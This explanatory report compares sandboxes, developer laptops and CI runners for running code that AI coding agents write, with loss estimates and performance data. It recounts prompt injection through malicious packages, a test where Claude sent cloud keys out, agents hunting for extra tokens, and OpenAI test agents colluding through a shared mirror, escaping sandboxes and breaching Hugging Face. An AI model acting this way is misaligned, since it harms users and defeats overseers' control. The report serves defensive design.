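# Where to run code written by an AI model: sandboxes, developer machines and CI runners compared

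## What happens when code written by a model runs

An AI coding agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command shell, that it uses over many steps to write and change software. Earlier coding assistants mostly produced text for a programmer to copy. An agent also runs commands, including programs it has just written, and uses the results to choose its next step. Often nobody has read the code before it runs. Whoever sets up an agent therefore has to decide where that code may run and what it may access. The usual options are a developer's own computer, a server that several people share, the machines that build and release a company's software, and a sandbox, which is an environment built to run untrusted code. A bad program can do far more damage in some of these places than in others, mostly because of how computers ordinarily run programs.

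### From a request to a running process

Suppose a developer opens a terminal in a project folder, starts an agent and types "fix the failing test". The request goes first to the harness, an ordinary program that carries out the actions the model requests and returns the results. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are harnesses. The harness adds a list of available tools and a few facts about the machine, such as the current folder, and sends it all to the model.

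The model replies with text, which is all it can produce. According to Florida Atlantic University's course page *Harnesses & the Agent Loop*, a model cannot open a file or run a command. It can only write a request in an agreed format, here to run `pytest`, a program that runs a project's Python tests. The programmer Willison explains in *How coding agents work* that the harness picks that request out of the reply, probably by simple pattern matching, and executes it. Nothing on the computer changes until the harness does this.

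When the harness starts `pytest`, the operating system creates a process, which is a running program with its own share of memory. Every process belongs to a user account, which the operating system uses to determine what the process may read, change or delete. A new process normally gets the rights of the account that started it. The developer started the harness and the harness started `pytest`, so `pytest` can do whatever the developer can do. UT Austin's lecture slides *Coding agent fundamentals* follow the same path through model, harness and operating system, and label the last step "ordinary permissions".

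The kernel, the core of the operating system that controls files, memory, devices and the network, enforces those permissions. To open the test file, `pytest` makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel. The kernel checks whether the account may read the file, then opens it or refuses. It does not check who wrote the program. If a line in the test file tries to open the developer's private login key, the kernel opens that too, because the account may read it.

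A login key is one kind of credential, meaning a key, token or password that lets its holder act on a system. Developers' accounts tend to hold several, for code repositories, cloud services and package registries. Where code runs matters much more when the code can read credentials, because a copied credential works from anywhere, even after the developer deletes the process or wipes the laptop.

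When the tests finish, the harness adds their output to the conversation and queries the model again. The model proposes an edit, then another test run, and the loop ends when the model replies without requesting a tool. One user request can involve hundreds of tool calls, according to *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* by the OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026).

### Where the model computes and where its code executes

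This example usually involves two computers. The model runs on its provider's servers, which send back text, and `pytest` runs the code on the developer's laptop. Good security at the provider therefore doesn't limit what the code can do to the laptop, though people easily assume it does.

The separation also lets an operator fix the problem by moving the code without moving the model. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes how the institute's testing software, Inspect, stays outside the sandbox and sends commands into it. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a move to a similar design. Anthropic's hosted agents first kept the harness, the session log, the generated code and credentials in a single container, so an attacker who could get the model to read its own environment could obtain the credentials. Anthropic then moved the harness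 out of the container and put the credentials where the generated code couldn't reach them.

An agent described as sandboxed may still run some code outside the sandbox, so each tool needs to be checked separately. UK AISI's *Sandboxing*, part of the Inspect documentation, warns that a tool's own code runs in the main process, and only the work that the tool explicitly sends to the sandbox runs inside it. Inspect's "local" sandbox type provides no sandbox and runs commands as the current user. Similarly, Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox covers only its own shell tool, and tools that the user connects from other sources have to supply their own protection.

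A sandbox's host is the machine and operating system it runs on. A sandbox is defined by its isolation boundary, a mechanism that stops code on one side from reading, changing or contacting things on the other. Two common kinds of sandbox, containers and virtual machines, differ in which kernel handles the system calls made by the code inside. A container is a group of processes that has its own view of files and the network but shares the host's kernel. `pytest` running in a container might see none of the developer's files outside the project folder, but its request to open a file still goes to the host's kernel. A virtual machine is a computer imitated in software, with its own kernel that handles the system calls `pytest` makes inside it. A microVM is a small virtual machine that starts quickly.

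Once the developer accepts the fix and pushes it to the team's repository, the test also runs on a CI (continuous integration) runner, a machine that automatically builds, tests and sometimes releases software when a repository changes. The runner executes the same test file under a different account, with different credentials, and nobody types a command to start it. A runner is deploy-capable if it holds or can obtain credentials to publish software or change production systems. On such a runner, the test that the model wrote could access those credentials.

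### Four ways the code does harm

The simplest failure is an accident. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes how the developer Sebastien Guillemot asked Claude for a script to delete temporary files left behind by other agents. When the agent tested the script, it correctly flagged the home directory as too dangerous to delete, but the test's cleanup step then deleted the directory because the test and cleanup used the same variable name. Guillemot recovered most of the data from logs and other copies.

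Prompt injection is text planted in material an agent reads, such as a comment next to the failing test, so that the agent follows it as an instruction. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* treats this as the main threat to coding agents and says it can arrive through repositories, pull requests, project histories and agents' instruction files. Attackers already use the technique. In February 2026 researchers found 19 malicious packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code, some of them imitating AI coding tools. Help Net Security's *Self-spreading npm malware targets developers in new supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the malware added a rogue tool server to the settings of Claude Code, Cursor and other assistants. The attackers could use this server to give the assistant hidden instructions to read sensitive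 files and send them out.

A hostile software package can do damage without misleading the model. If a test fails because a library is out of date, an agent may sensibly update the library and install malicious code in the process. On November 17, 2026, someone published two malicious versions of Microsoft's official agent-framework package on PyPI, the Python registry. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026) reported that the added code ran whenever Python started, even if no program used the package. It searched the environments of up to 300 other processes for secrets, copied credential files and tried to request fresh cloud tokens. The framework still worked normally, so a passing test would not have revealed the malicious code.

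Finally, a model may go beyond its instructions to finish a task. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case from the company's internal incident log in which an agent hit an authentication error partway through a job and, without asking, began searching environment variables and configuration files for other tokens it could use. A test that fails because it cannot log in to a database could prompt the same behavior. Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* reports that in October 2026 Anthropic disclosed a further set of cases in which Claude had worked around restrictions on outside websites, including some government sites. By then, models from both OpenAI and Anthropic had reached real-world systems during safety tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

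Anthropic's list of causes is slightly different. It leaves out packages, because it covers only the agent's own reasons for a dangerous action, and it adds a misaligned model pursuing its own goal, which Anthropic says it does not currently see in practice. These causes can be hard to tell apart from outside, because an agent that reads a token file makes the same system call whether it is confused, hijacked or just trying to finish its task.

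An isolation boundary restricts system calls regardless of why the code makes them. Suppose a failing test runs in a sandbox that holds a copy of the project and no credentials. A faulty cleanup step can delete only the copy. Code that tries to collect keys finds none, whether it came from an injected instruction or a malicious package. An over-diligent agent whose login fails has no second token to try, so it must report the failure. This protection doesn't depend on correctly guessing anyone's intentions, which is a major practical advantage over methods that try to recognise bad behaviour.

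Isolation protects the surrounding systems only while the code runs inside the sandbox. The agent's finished patch leaves the sandbox, and a harmful patch will do damage on whatever machine runs it next, so somebody still has to review the code before it goes into a product.

### Why reading the code first is not enough

Reading the code before it runs, instead of using a sandbox, can work for one short script, but agents produce far more than that. In an example from UT Austin's slides, a single prompt about a search bug starts six separate processes, including two test runs and several code checkers. A long task can take hundreds of tool calls, and reading everything carefully would take more time than the agent saves. In practice, people approve actions without much checking (Claude Code's users accept 93% of its permission prompts).

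Software can do the reading instead. On several Claude Code plans, a classifier now screens tool calls by default, as Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* explains. A classifier does not tire, but it misses some dangerous actions. When Anthropic tested its system on 52 overeager actions from real sessions, it let 17% through, though this figure is rough because the sample was small. On 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, it missed 5.7%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Reading the code more closely would not have helped, because the code contains no record of what the user wanted.

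The reviewer also can't see much of the code that will run. Approving a one-line command to install a package brings in whatever the registry serves at that moment. Packages depend on other packages, and modern applications often pull in hundreds or thousands, according to heise online's *npm tackles its riskiest security issues*. Until version 12 came out on July 8, 2026, npm automatically ran the installation scripts of all these dependencies. It now runs only the scripts that a project has approved, a change that GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) announced in June.

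The new default closes one route, but it does not make the packages themselves trustworthy, as the developer blog coderbyheart cautions in *npm 12 stops running your dependencies' code*. Malicious code in a package can still run when a program loads it. In early 2026, a compromised Python package for the cryptocurrency exchange dYdX opened a channel for remote commands as soon as a program imported it. The copies in dYdX's public GitHub repository were clean, according to The Hacker News' *Compromised dYdX npm and PyPI Packages Deliver Wallet Stealers and RAT Malware* (2026), so reviewing the source there would not have revealed the malicious code.

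A package with valid proof of origin can also be malicious. In May 2026 attackers hijacked the release process of TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported that the malicious versions carried valid provenance records, the signed statements of how and where a package was built. Waiting to install new releases helps somewhat, because researchers often catch bad ones quickly. GitHub's update service, Dependabot, now holds back routine updates until a release is three days old. An agent that runs an install command itself bypasses Dependabot, so it gets no such delay unless someone configures one.

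Even complete, carefully read code may behave differently on different machines. The npm malware of February 2026 stole some credentials immediately, then waited 48 to 96 hours before running its second, more thorough stage. It skipped the wait if it detected a CI runner, but a trial run on a laptop would have missed the second stage. Non-malicious code can also depend on its surroundings. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes an agent that cleared out an old test folder on a Windows computer. The folder contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary folders but point to other locations, in this case the developer's working files. The cleanup followed them and deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes. On a computer without the junctions, the same operation would have removed only the old test files, so a reviewer could not have seen the danger from the command alone.

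Human and automated reviewers also face a technical limit. A harness can inspect a command before starting it, but NVIDIA points out that the harness cannot see or control what a subprocess does once it is running. An approved `pytest` can start a second program, which can start a third. Attackers exploit this by using a permitted tool to reach a forbidden one. Operating system controls sit beneath these processes and apply to each one, however it started.

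## Listing what the code can reach and who shares its environment

Before choosing a sandbox, an operator needs to know what a bad run could damage in each place the code might run. This means listing, for each place, who else shares the environment, which credentials and network destinations the code can reach, and what remains after the run ends. Most entries are quick to write down, but people tend to miss the indirect ones, such as a server that two runs share or a file that another program will execute later.

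### The four parts of the list

A co-tenant is any other person, team, customer or run that shares the host or its supporting services. This includes other runs of the same agent, and runs on separate machines that get their software through the same package mirror (an internal server that keeps copies of packages from public registries).

The list should include every credential the code could read or request. Some are stored in files and others in environment variables, which are settings that a program inherits from whatever started it. Code on a cloud machine can often also request temporary keys from the provider's metadata service, an internal address that answers requests from that machine. Each entry should record what the credential permits and when it expires, since a cloud key might allow anything from reading one folder to deleting all the company's databases.

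The operator lists the network destinations that the code can contact directly, then those that each destination can contact. A sandbox without an internet connection can still reach the internet if the code can get a package mirror to fetch an outside address. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* suggests thinking of an allowed domain as a grant of capabilities, because code can use every function the site offers, including file uploads.

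The last part of the list covers what remains after the code has run: files in a shared folder, caches, background processes, published packages, and the notes that some agents keep between sessions. Anthropic points out that if a prompt injection gets into those notes, the agent loads it again every time it starts.

One task may need several lists. *Sandlock* (2026), a paper on confining agents' code on Linux, gives the example of an agent that installs JavaScript packages and then tests the program. The installation needs the network, but the tests shouldn't keep that access.

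A list of what the code can reach and who shares its environment is unreliable if it is written from memory. When AISI let an agent explore a sandbox with restricted network access, the agent worked out the institute's name, the operator's full name and part of the cloud set-up.

All four parts mattered in an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. The company was testing how well its models could attack software. Each run had its own container without direct internet access and got its packages from an internal mirror. According to OpenAI's technical report, many runs used the same mirror and the same credential for it. The agents used that credential to leave files for one another, so they could exchange messages without exploiting a security flaw. They then exploited previously unknown flaws in the mirror's software to reach the internet through it, and between July 11 and 13 they compromised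 parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. On July 19, agents running on a different model found key material that earlier runs had left in the mirror's cache and used it to regain administrator access.

A list of what the code could reach and who shared its environment could have included the shared credential, the mirror's own internet connection and the cache that remained after each run. Those three entries would have made it hard to describe the containers as separate. The list could not have included flaws that nobody knew about.

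### A laptop, a CI runner and a disposable sandbox

These are typical entries. Any real machine will differ in places.

| | Developer's laptop | CI runner | Disposable sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-tenants | The developer's other programs and agents | Other jobs on the runner, and everyone who uses its caches and mirrors | Other sandboxes on the same host or behind the same mirror |
| Credentials | Login keys, cloud keys, registry tokens, passwords in project files | A repository token; if deploy-capable, publishing and production credentials too | None, unless the operator passes them in |
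| Network | The internet, the local network, programs listening on the laptop itself | Registries and the repository, often internal and cloud systems | Allowed destinations, and whatever those can contact |
| What survives | Everything the code writes, and any process it leaves running | Caches, built packages, releases, changes to production | The patch, the logs, changes to any mounted folder |

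Credentials are the longest part of the list for a laptop. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* names the usual files, which hold saved Git passwords, keys for three large cloud providers, Docker and Kubernetes logins, package registry tokens and private keys. Some of these files are often in the project folder, so even read-only access to the code can expose them. In a February 2026 test, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into starting Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine set-up work but included a request to read the cloud keys and send them to an outside address. Claude sent the keys in 24 of 25 repeats of that prompt.

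Code on a laptop can also keep running after the command that started it ends. UT Austin's slides on operating system isolation give the example of a teacher who runs a student's homework under the teacher's own account. The student's program could start a background process that continues after the grading ends, or rewrite the tests so they all pass. The same risks apply when an agent runs an unfamiliar project's tests.

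On a CI runner, the credentials are usually present before the job begins. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "ambient authority" for credentials and permissions that an environment supplies automatically, and argues that CI systems amplify the privileges of an agent that can use them. In the Hugging Face intrusion, agents used a key they had found to change a private repository and open a draft pull request (a proposal to merge a change), and the repository's CI workflow then ran their code. The code only contacted an outside address, and the change never reached production, but permission to edit source code had allowed the agents to run a program on someone else's machine. A CI runner's list should therefore include everyone who can trigger a job.

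In a disposable sandbox, the list of what the code can reach starts almost empty, and the operator adds to it. The University of Cambridge's *Docker sandboxes for agentic AI* describes one microVM product in which the code starts with access to the project's files, a limited network connection and anything the user brings in. The code can't reach the host's processes or other files, or any secrets the user hasn't passed in.

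*Sandbox Network Isolation* describes what code can reach from the sandboxes that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, runs on a shared cluster of machines. With default settings, a sandbox can contact only the cluster's name server and the other parts of its own run. It holds no key for the model provider, and a network rule blocks the cloud metadata service. All runs send outbound traffic from one public address, so a website that blocks the address because of one run blocks the others too. The runs also share a namespace, a named division of the cluster, which METR warns is not a boundary on its own. If the operator allows access to an outside host, that host receives whatever the code puts in its requests, even when the rules permit only downloads.

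Disposable sandboxes most often fail on the point in the last row of the table. Many users mount their project folder, so the sandbox works on the real files instead of a copy. According to Docker's documentation, an agent can then change files including build files, CI configuration, editor settings and Git hooks, which are scripts that Git runs automatically, for example at each commit. If the agent alters a commit hook, Git will run the altered script on the developer's laptop at the next commit, with all of the developer's rights, even if the sandbox has been deleted. For this reason, NVIDIA recommends blocking writes to such configuration files wherever they are. Docker offers a mode that mounts the original repository read-only.

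### Three axes and two questions

After making the list, the operator can decide what to restrict. UK AISI's protocol for testing AI models classifies isolation along three axes. Tooling covers which tools the model may use and whether it can execute code. Host isolation prevents the model from escaping to the host machine or compromising it. Network isolation controls the model's contact with outside systems.

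For the agent that is fixing a failing test, an operator could restrict the tooling axis by replacing the command shell with a single tool that runs `pytest`. This achieves little if the agent can also edit the test files, since `pytest` executes whatever code they contain. The host axis then determines whether that code can reach the rest of the machine, and the network axis determines what it can contact.

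An operator can be strict on one axis and relaxed on another, depending on the work. The institute's toolkit offers containers for simpler tests and full virtual machines for high-risk ones, and AISI's later *Engineering Playbook* describes the aim as "matching containment to the risk of the work". Other researchers use the axes as shorthand. In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) compare five products under the code T0.H2.N2, which gives a level for each axis and here means one operator running untrusted code on its own infrastructure. The comparison leaves out attacks by one customer on another, so an operator whose list includes outside customers needs other evidence before relying on these products.

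As defined, none of the three axes covers what the operator has put inside the sandbox. In *Your AI Agent Will Run Untrusted Code. Now What?*, Cohen and Fogel (2026) reduce the choice of sandbox to two questions: what is the operator isolating from, and what is inside with the code? If the threat is programs from unknown users, they recommend a microVM and detection of escape attempts. If it is prompt injection, they recommend network isolation and limits on which files the agent can read. The second question concerns production credentials, readable files, and output that goes back to the model.

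They conclude that a microVM with Amazon cloud keys inside isn't meaningfully more secure than a container with the same keys. They both work for Pillar Security, a vendor of AI security products, so they have a commercial reason to stress the danger. Their reasoning is sound, though, and other researchers have built on the same distinction. *SideKernel* (2026), a paper describing a microVM sandbox for Macs, separates a "south boundary" between the sandbox and its host from a "north boundary" between the sandbox and all other machines. The south boundary protects the host, but only the north boundary stops hostile code from sending out the data inside the sandbox, and a separate kernel doesn't strengthen the north boundary.

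### Estimating the loss

Anthropic divides an agent's risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage the failure could do. That damage has two parts, damage inside the isolation boundary and damage outside it.

Let n be the number of runs in a year and p the chance that a run does harm, so that n × p is the expected number of harmful runs. Each harmful run causes a loss I inside the boundary. With probability q the boundary also fails, which adds a loss O outside it. On average, then, a harmful run costs I + q × O, and

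**Expected yearly loss = n × p × (I + q × O)**

The damage from a stolen deploy key belongs in I, even though it happens on production systems outside the sandbox. The code can cause this damage without escaping the sandbox if it can read the key and find a network route to use it or send it out.

All the figures in this example are invented. A company has 10,000 runs a year, and one in a thousand does harm, so ten are harmful. Harm outside the boundary costs $1 million. The boundary fails in 1 of 100 harmful runs for a container and 1 of 10,000 for a microVM. The loss inside the boundary, I, is $500,000 if a deploy key is there. Without the key it is $500, roughly the cost of discarding and redoing the work. For a container with the key, the expected yearly loss is 10 × ($500,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000), or $5.1 million.

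| | Container (q = 0.01) | MicroVM (q = 0.0001) |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy key inside (I = $500,000) | $5,100,000 | $5,001,000 |
| No deploy key (I = $500) | $105,000 | $6,000 |

Removing the key saves nearly $5 million with either boundary. Switching to a microVM saves $99,000 whether or not the key is there. The switch eliminates 94% of the loss when the key is absent but only 2% when it is present, because a stronger boundary does not protect what is inside it. The contents matter more than the boundary whenever I is larger than q × O, which is $10,000 for this container, and few production credentials are worth less than that.

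*Sandboxing & Isolation*, a checklist from the Security Alliance, has much the same questions as the four-part list. It recommends that readers with several high-risk answers prefer a microVM, and it also recommends short-lived credentials. Given these figures, an operator with a valuable key in the sandbox should deal with the credentials first.

The $5 million totals are probably too high because they assume ten lost deploy keys, and a company would presumably stop keeping the key in the same place after the first loss. The comparison still holds for a single harmful run, which costs an average of $510,000 with the container and $500,100 with the microVM.

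Real values for p and q are hard to get. In one cybersecurity test, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. That rate, about 8%, is some eighty times the invented p. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that nobody is thought to have come to real harm, and that the institute tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off. Ordinary coding work should produce a much lower rate. The value of q depends heavily on the set-up. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* introduces a benchmark in which models often got out of containers with common misconfigurations.

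Anthropic reports that better training and safeguards have steadily reduced the chance of failure, while the possible damage grows as agents get more access. If the chance of failure halves while the losses triple, the expected loss rises by half.

### Why neighbors and repeated flaws raise the loss

Each co-tenant increases O, because an escape can damage that tenant's data too. Suppose ten teams share one host, each with 10,000 runs a year, no deploy keys and $1 million at stake, and that code escaping from any container can reach every team's data. O is then $10 million, so a harmful run costs $100,500 on average, up from $10,500 with one team. The host also has 100 harmful runs a year instead of ten, which brings the expected annual loss to $10.05 million. That is about $1 million per team, compared with $105,000 for a team running the same containers on its own host.

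Each team's loss rises almost tenfold, even though its own code hasn't changed, because its neighbors' runs can now harm it. MicroVMs help much more here, cutting the loss to $15,000 per team. Separate hosts are not enough if the teams still share a package mirror that holds something valuable, as OpenAI's runs did.

Another weakness of the formula is that it treats q as a fixed chance that applies independently to each harmful run. A software flaw that lets one run out will usually let out the next run that tries it. An operator who has watched a boundary hold for a year might reasonably estimate a tiny q, but that estimate becomes useless once someone finds such a flaw.

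For the single company with microVMs and no deploy key, the expected loss outside the boundary is only $1,000 a year if q stays fixed at 0.0001. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that a run discovers a flaw halfway through the year and that every later harmful run uses it. About six runs would then get out, including the one that discovered the flaw, and they would cost $6 million. A 5% chance of that is an expected loss of $300,000, three hundred times the first estimate. The $6 million loss would come in about one year in twenty, with no sign of a problem in the other years.

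The breaches by OpenAI's agents looked more like related events than random ones. On July 9 one agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox, and a second did so independently the same night. Separate runs later reproduced the same method of extracting files from Hugging Face. One agent found 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials and posted them on the message board for the others.

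The harmful runs were also spread unevenly across the tasks. No model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents also became more likely to join in the longer they worked. An average p from easy jobs would therefore be too low for a batch of long or impossible ones.

When a flaw works every time, the loss depends on how many runs follow its discovery. If the company in the example stopped all its runs within a week, about 1.2 runs would get out instead of six, and the expected loss would fall from $300,000 to about $60,000. OpenAI had a chance to stop early on June 27, when a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity. Staff traced the activity to the agents' use of the mirror but advised that the run did not need to be stopped, and heavy activity continued until the mirror failed on July 4. OpenAI is now building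 tools that can halt a whole category of runs at once.

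## Choosing what separates the code from the host

Once an operator has kept valuable credentials out of the sandbox, the expected loss depends largely on q, the chance that a harmful run gets past the isolation boundary. The available boundaries differ mainly in which program handles the code's system calls. Suppose the failing test needs a settings file, so `pytest` makes a system call to open `config.json`. Without a sandbox, that call goes straight to the host's kernel. Each kind of boundary changes the call's path, which changes what has to fail before the code can reach the host.

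### Restrictions inside a programming language

WebAssembly is a program format that browsers and some servers can run. A WebAssembly program can't make system calls. It can use only its own block of memory and the functions provided by its runtime (the program executing it). To open `config.json`, it calls one of those functions. The runtime checks whether the operator has granted access to the file's folder and, if so, makes the system call.

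The code reaches the host if a bug in the WebAssembly runtime lets it write outside its own memory or misuse one of the functions it can call. The code then has all the rights of the runtime's process, unless the operator has added another boundary. *Mewz* (2024) adds one by running WebAssembly programs inside a small virtual machine.

Most of a coding agent's work won't run in WebAssembly. Somebody has to compile each program for it first. Python already has a WebAssembly version, but packages with compiled parts, such as NumPy, need their own. WebAssembly's standard system interface also can't start another program, so a test that launches a compiler, a shell or Git will fail. According to *Nanvix* (2026), a paper on a fast operating system for short-lived cloud programs, WebAssembly platforms start quickly and fit many programs on one server, but they give up security and compatibility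 to do it. Only two of the 22 agent sandboxes that *SideKernel* lists rely on a language runtime.

Restricting ordinary Python from within the interpreter works even less well. An operator can delete Python's `open` function, but the rest of the interpreter and any compiled package can still open files through the same system call.

### Operating-system rules

The operator can instead let `pytest` make its system call and have the host's kernel apply extra rules to it. On Linux, these rules usually come from seccomp and Landlock. Seccomp runs first and filters calls by type and by their simple numeric arguments. It can't filter by file name, because the call passes only a pointer to the name and seccomp can't follow pointers. Landlock acts later, when the kernel looks up the file, and blocks access if `config.json` is outside the permitted folders.

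Bubblewrap, another Linux tool, gives the program a private view of the file system, so files outside the permitted folders don't appear. On a Mac, Seatbelt has the kernel check each operation against a written profile. Several coding agents build their own sandboxes from these tools.

*Sandlock* combines Landlock and seccomp, and adds a supervisor process for decisions that depend on what the program is doing at the time. The supervisor can also redirect the program's writes to a separate copy, which the operator can keep or discard after the run. Ordinary tools, including `pytest`, ran unmodified once they had access to their temporary folders.

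The host's kernel enforces all these rules. Code can escape through a gap in the rules or by exploiting a kernel flaw through a call they allow. Sandlock's threat model excludes kernel flaws, and its developers recommend a microVM where hostile tenants share a machine. SideKernel leaves open whether Seatbelt is weaker than a microVM, since the answer depends on the attack.

### Containers

A container gets its own view of files and the network from a kernel feature called namespaces, which also hide the host's other processes. The kernel's control groups limit how much memory and processor time the container can use. Most container software also adds a seccomp filter and removes some of the powers of root, the administrator account that can normally do anything on a Linux machine.

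When `pytest` tries to open `config.json`, the host's kernel looks for the file in the container's own file tree and opens it. Control groups stop a runaway test from using up all the memory, but they aren't involved in finding or opening files.

Code escapes a container through a flaw in the host's kernel, a flaw in the program that sets up the container (usually runC), or a setting that gives the code too much access. Because the code uses the host's kernel, the container does little to reduce how much kernel code is open to attack, except where seccomp blocks a system call.

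### gVisor

Google's gVisor puts a substitute kernel between the container and the host. This kernel, called the Sentry, is an ordinary program that reimplements much of Linux in Go, a language that prevents many memory errors. It intercepts the request for `config.json` and handles it itself. If it needs a file from the host, a separate process called the Gofer fetches it.

An attacker who exploits a flaw in gVisor's Sentry controls a process that can make only a limited set of system calls to the host. To get further, the attacker usually needs a second flaw, in the host's kernel or in the Gofer. *Securing Operating Systems Through Fine-grained Kernel Access Limitation for IoT Systems* (2025) rates gVisor's isolation below that of Kata Containers, which uses virtual machines, because the host still handles some of gVisor's calls.

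gVisor also doesn't necessarily make private copies of files that come from the host. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) examines how this leaks information through the page cache, the kernel's in-memory copy of recently used files. The paper covers leaks between virtual machines as well, so an operator with sensitive workloads shouldn't let them share storage under any of these options.

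### Virtual machines and separate machines

In a microVM, `pytest` sends its request to the guest kernel, the one inside the virtual machine. The guest kernel finds `config.json` on a virtual disk. If it needs to read the disk, it sends a request to a monitor, a program on the host that imitates the machine's hardware. Firecracker, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) developed, is one such monitor. The monitor reads the right part of a disk-image file and returns the data. The host's kernel never handles a request for `config.json` by name. Kata Containers wraps a similar virtual machine around each container, so operators can keep their usual container tools.

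The code can escape through the monitor or through KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that runs virtual machines on the processor. Firecracker runs inside a set of restrictions called a jailer, so an attacker who takes over the monitor still has to escape the jailer. An attacker who exploits a flaw in KVM can bypass both the monitor and the jailer, because KVM is part of the host's kernel.

A full virtual machine handles the file in the same way, but its monitor imitates much more hardware. *A Fresh Look at the Architecture and Performance of Contemporary Isolation Platforms* (2021) counted 7 devices in Firecracker, 16 in the Cloud Hypervisor monitor and more than 40 in QEMU, a common monitor for full virtual machines. Each imitated device is code that a hostile guest can attack. Some work needs devices that Firecracker lacks, though. AWS notes that Firecracker doesn't support graphics cards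 or other accelerators and can't pass the host's hardware through to the guest.

On a separate physical machine, `pytest` opens the file using that machine's kernel and disk. To reach the developer's computer, code that has taken over the whole machine would still need a network service there that it can attack, a credential that works there, or a developer who copies back a harmful file and runs it. The operator has to wipe the machine between users, including any firmware that the code could have changed.

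### What each option costs

Published start-up times are hard to compare because the measurements end at different points. Nanvix measured several options on the same machine, each running a small web server that returns whatever it receives. In the table, cold start is the time from sending a request to getting the answer when nothing is running yet. Round trip is the same measurement once everything is running. A snapshot is a saved copy of a virtual machine's memory, which the host can load instead of starting Linux from scratch.

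| | Cold start (median) | Round trip (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary process | 3.3 ms | 0.12 ms |
| gVisor | 161 ms | 0.39 ms |
| Firecracker, from scratch | 1,055 ms | 0.24 ms |
| Firecracker, from a snapshot | 69 ms | Not reported separately |
| Cloud Hypervisor, from scratch | 1,048 ms | 0.20 ms |
| Cloud Hypervisor, from a snapshot | 41 ms | Not reported separately |

gVisor's times varied widely, and the slowest 1% of its starts took more than a second. Firecracker's result looks bad beside the 125 ms that its developers advertise. But *Study of Firecracker MicroVM* (2020) explains that the advertised figure ends when the application's code begins to run, with a recommended minimal kernel. Nanvix also counted setting up the network and answering the request.

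Containers have the same problem. *Performance Study of Serverless Workloads in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) timed runC at 44 ms on its own and 61 ms beside a processor-heavy job. A complete Docker command takes longer. On the Sandlock developers' workstation, printing one word took about 6 ms through Sandlock and 44 times as long, roughly a quarter of a second, through Docker. So Docker can be slower to start than a microVM restored from a snapshot.

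Whether startup time matters depends on how often the operator starts a new sandbox. In a task with 200 tool calls, starting a new Firecracker machine for each call would add about 3.5 minutes if each one booted from scratch, or 14 seconds if each one was restored from a snapshot. Using one machine for the whole task adds about a second, and it also usually suits coding better because the agent needs its files to persist between calls.

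Loading software often takes longer than starting the sandbox. *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a container with three large Python packages, including PyTorch. When the server had no copy of the image, the container took 17.4 seconds to get ready, including 15 seconds to download and unpack the layer with the packages. In a separate test, restoring a snapshot with one of the packages already loaded took 0.29 to 0.42 seconds. Preparing packages in advance doesn't always work, since agents imported new ones after their first step in 31% of the 6,833 sessions studied.

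Once the code is running, the slowdown depends on what it does. Redis, an in-memory database, ran at full speed under Sandlock and at about 76% of full speed in Docker. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a healthcare company's agents, reports that with gVisor, reading files in sequence took roughly 20 to 40% longer and each new network connection took an extra 2 to 5 ms. The connection delay hardly matters to an agent that waits half a second or more for each reply from its model, but slower file access could matter more for a large build.

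A virtual machine can be faster or slower than a container, depending on the program. In *ParaCell*, Wu, Gu and colleagues (2026) measured a trivial system call at 404 nanoseconds in an ordinary container and 96 in a Kata-style virtual machine. They had turned on protections against processor side channels (leaks through timing and other indirect effects), which slow every entry to the host's kernel. Inside the virtual machine, the call went to the guest kernel and avoided that delay. But programs with scattered memory access ran up to 50% slower in the virtual machine, because the processor has to translate each memory address twice.

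The slowdown is much greater if the operator's server is itself a rented virtual machine. In this arrangement, called nested virtualization, many operations also go through the cloud provider's host. Earlier studies that Wu and colleagues cite found that it could cut input and output speed to less than a quarter and more than double container start-up time.

A small monitor adds little memory to each sandbox. *Putting a Padlock on Lambda* (2023) cites figures from Firecracker's developers of about 3 MB per virtual machine for Firecracker, 13 MB for Cloud Hypervisor and 131 MB for QEMU. The monitors for a hundred sandboxes would therefore use about 0.3 GB with Firecracker and 13 GB with QEMU, excluding guest memory. Snapshots can reduce guest memory. When Nanvix's developers replayed real cloud traffic at the same rate with and without snapshots, snapshots cut Firecracker's peak memory from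 2,211 MiB to 382 MiB.

Agents make the guests' memory hard to plan because their demand comes in bursts. Hosts often give virtual machines memory in 2 MB blocks for speed. On coding tasks with Claude Code, Wu and colleagues found that accounting for memory in 2 MB blocks wasted 23% on average, compared with 4 KB blocks.

These slowdowns affect only the time an agent spends running tools, which Wu and colleagues estimate is about 40% of its total time. The model and the agent's own start-up take the rest. A sandbox that makes tools 10% slower would lengthen the whole task by about 4%, so for most coding work, speed is a poor reason to choose a weaker boundary.

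### Misconfigured containers

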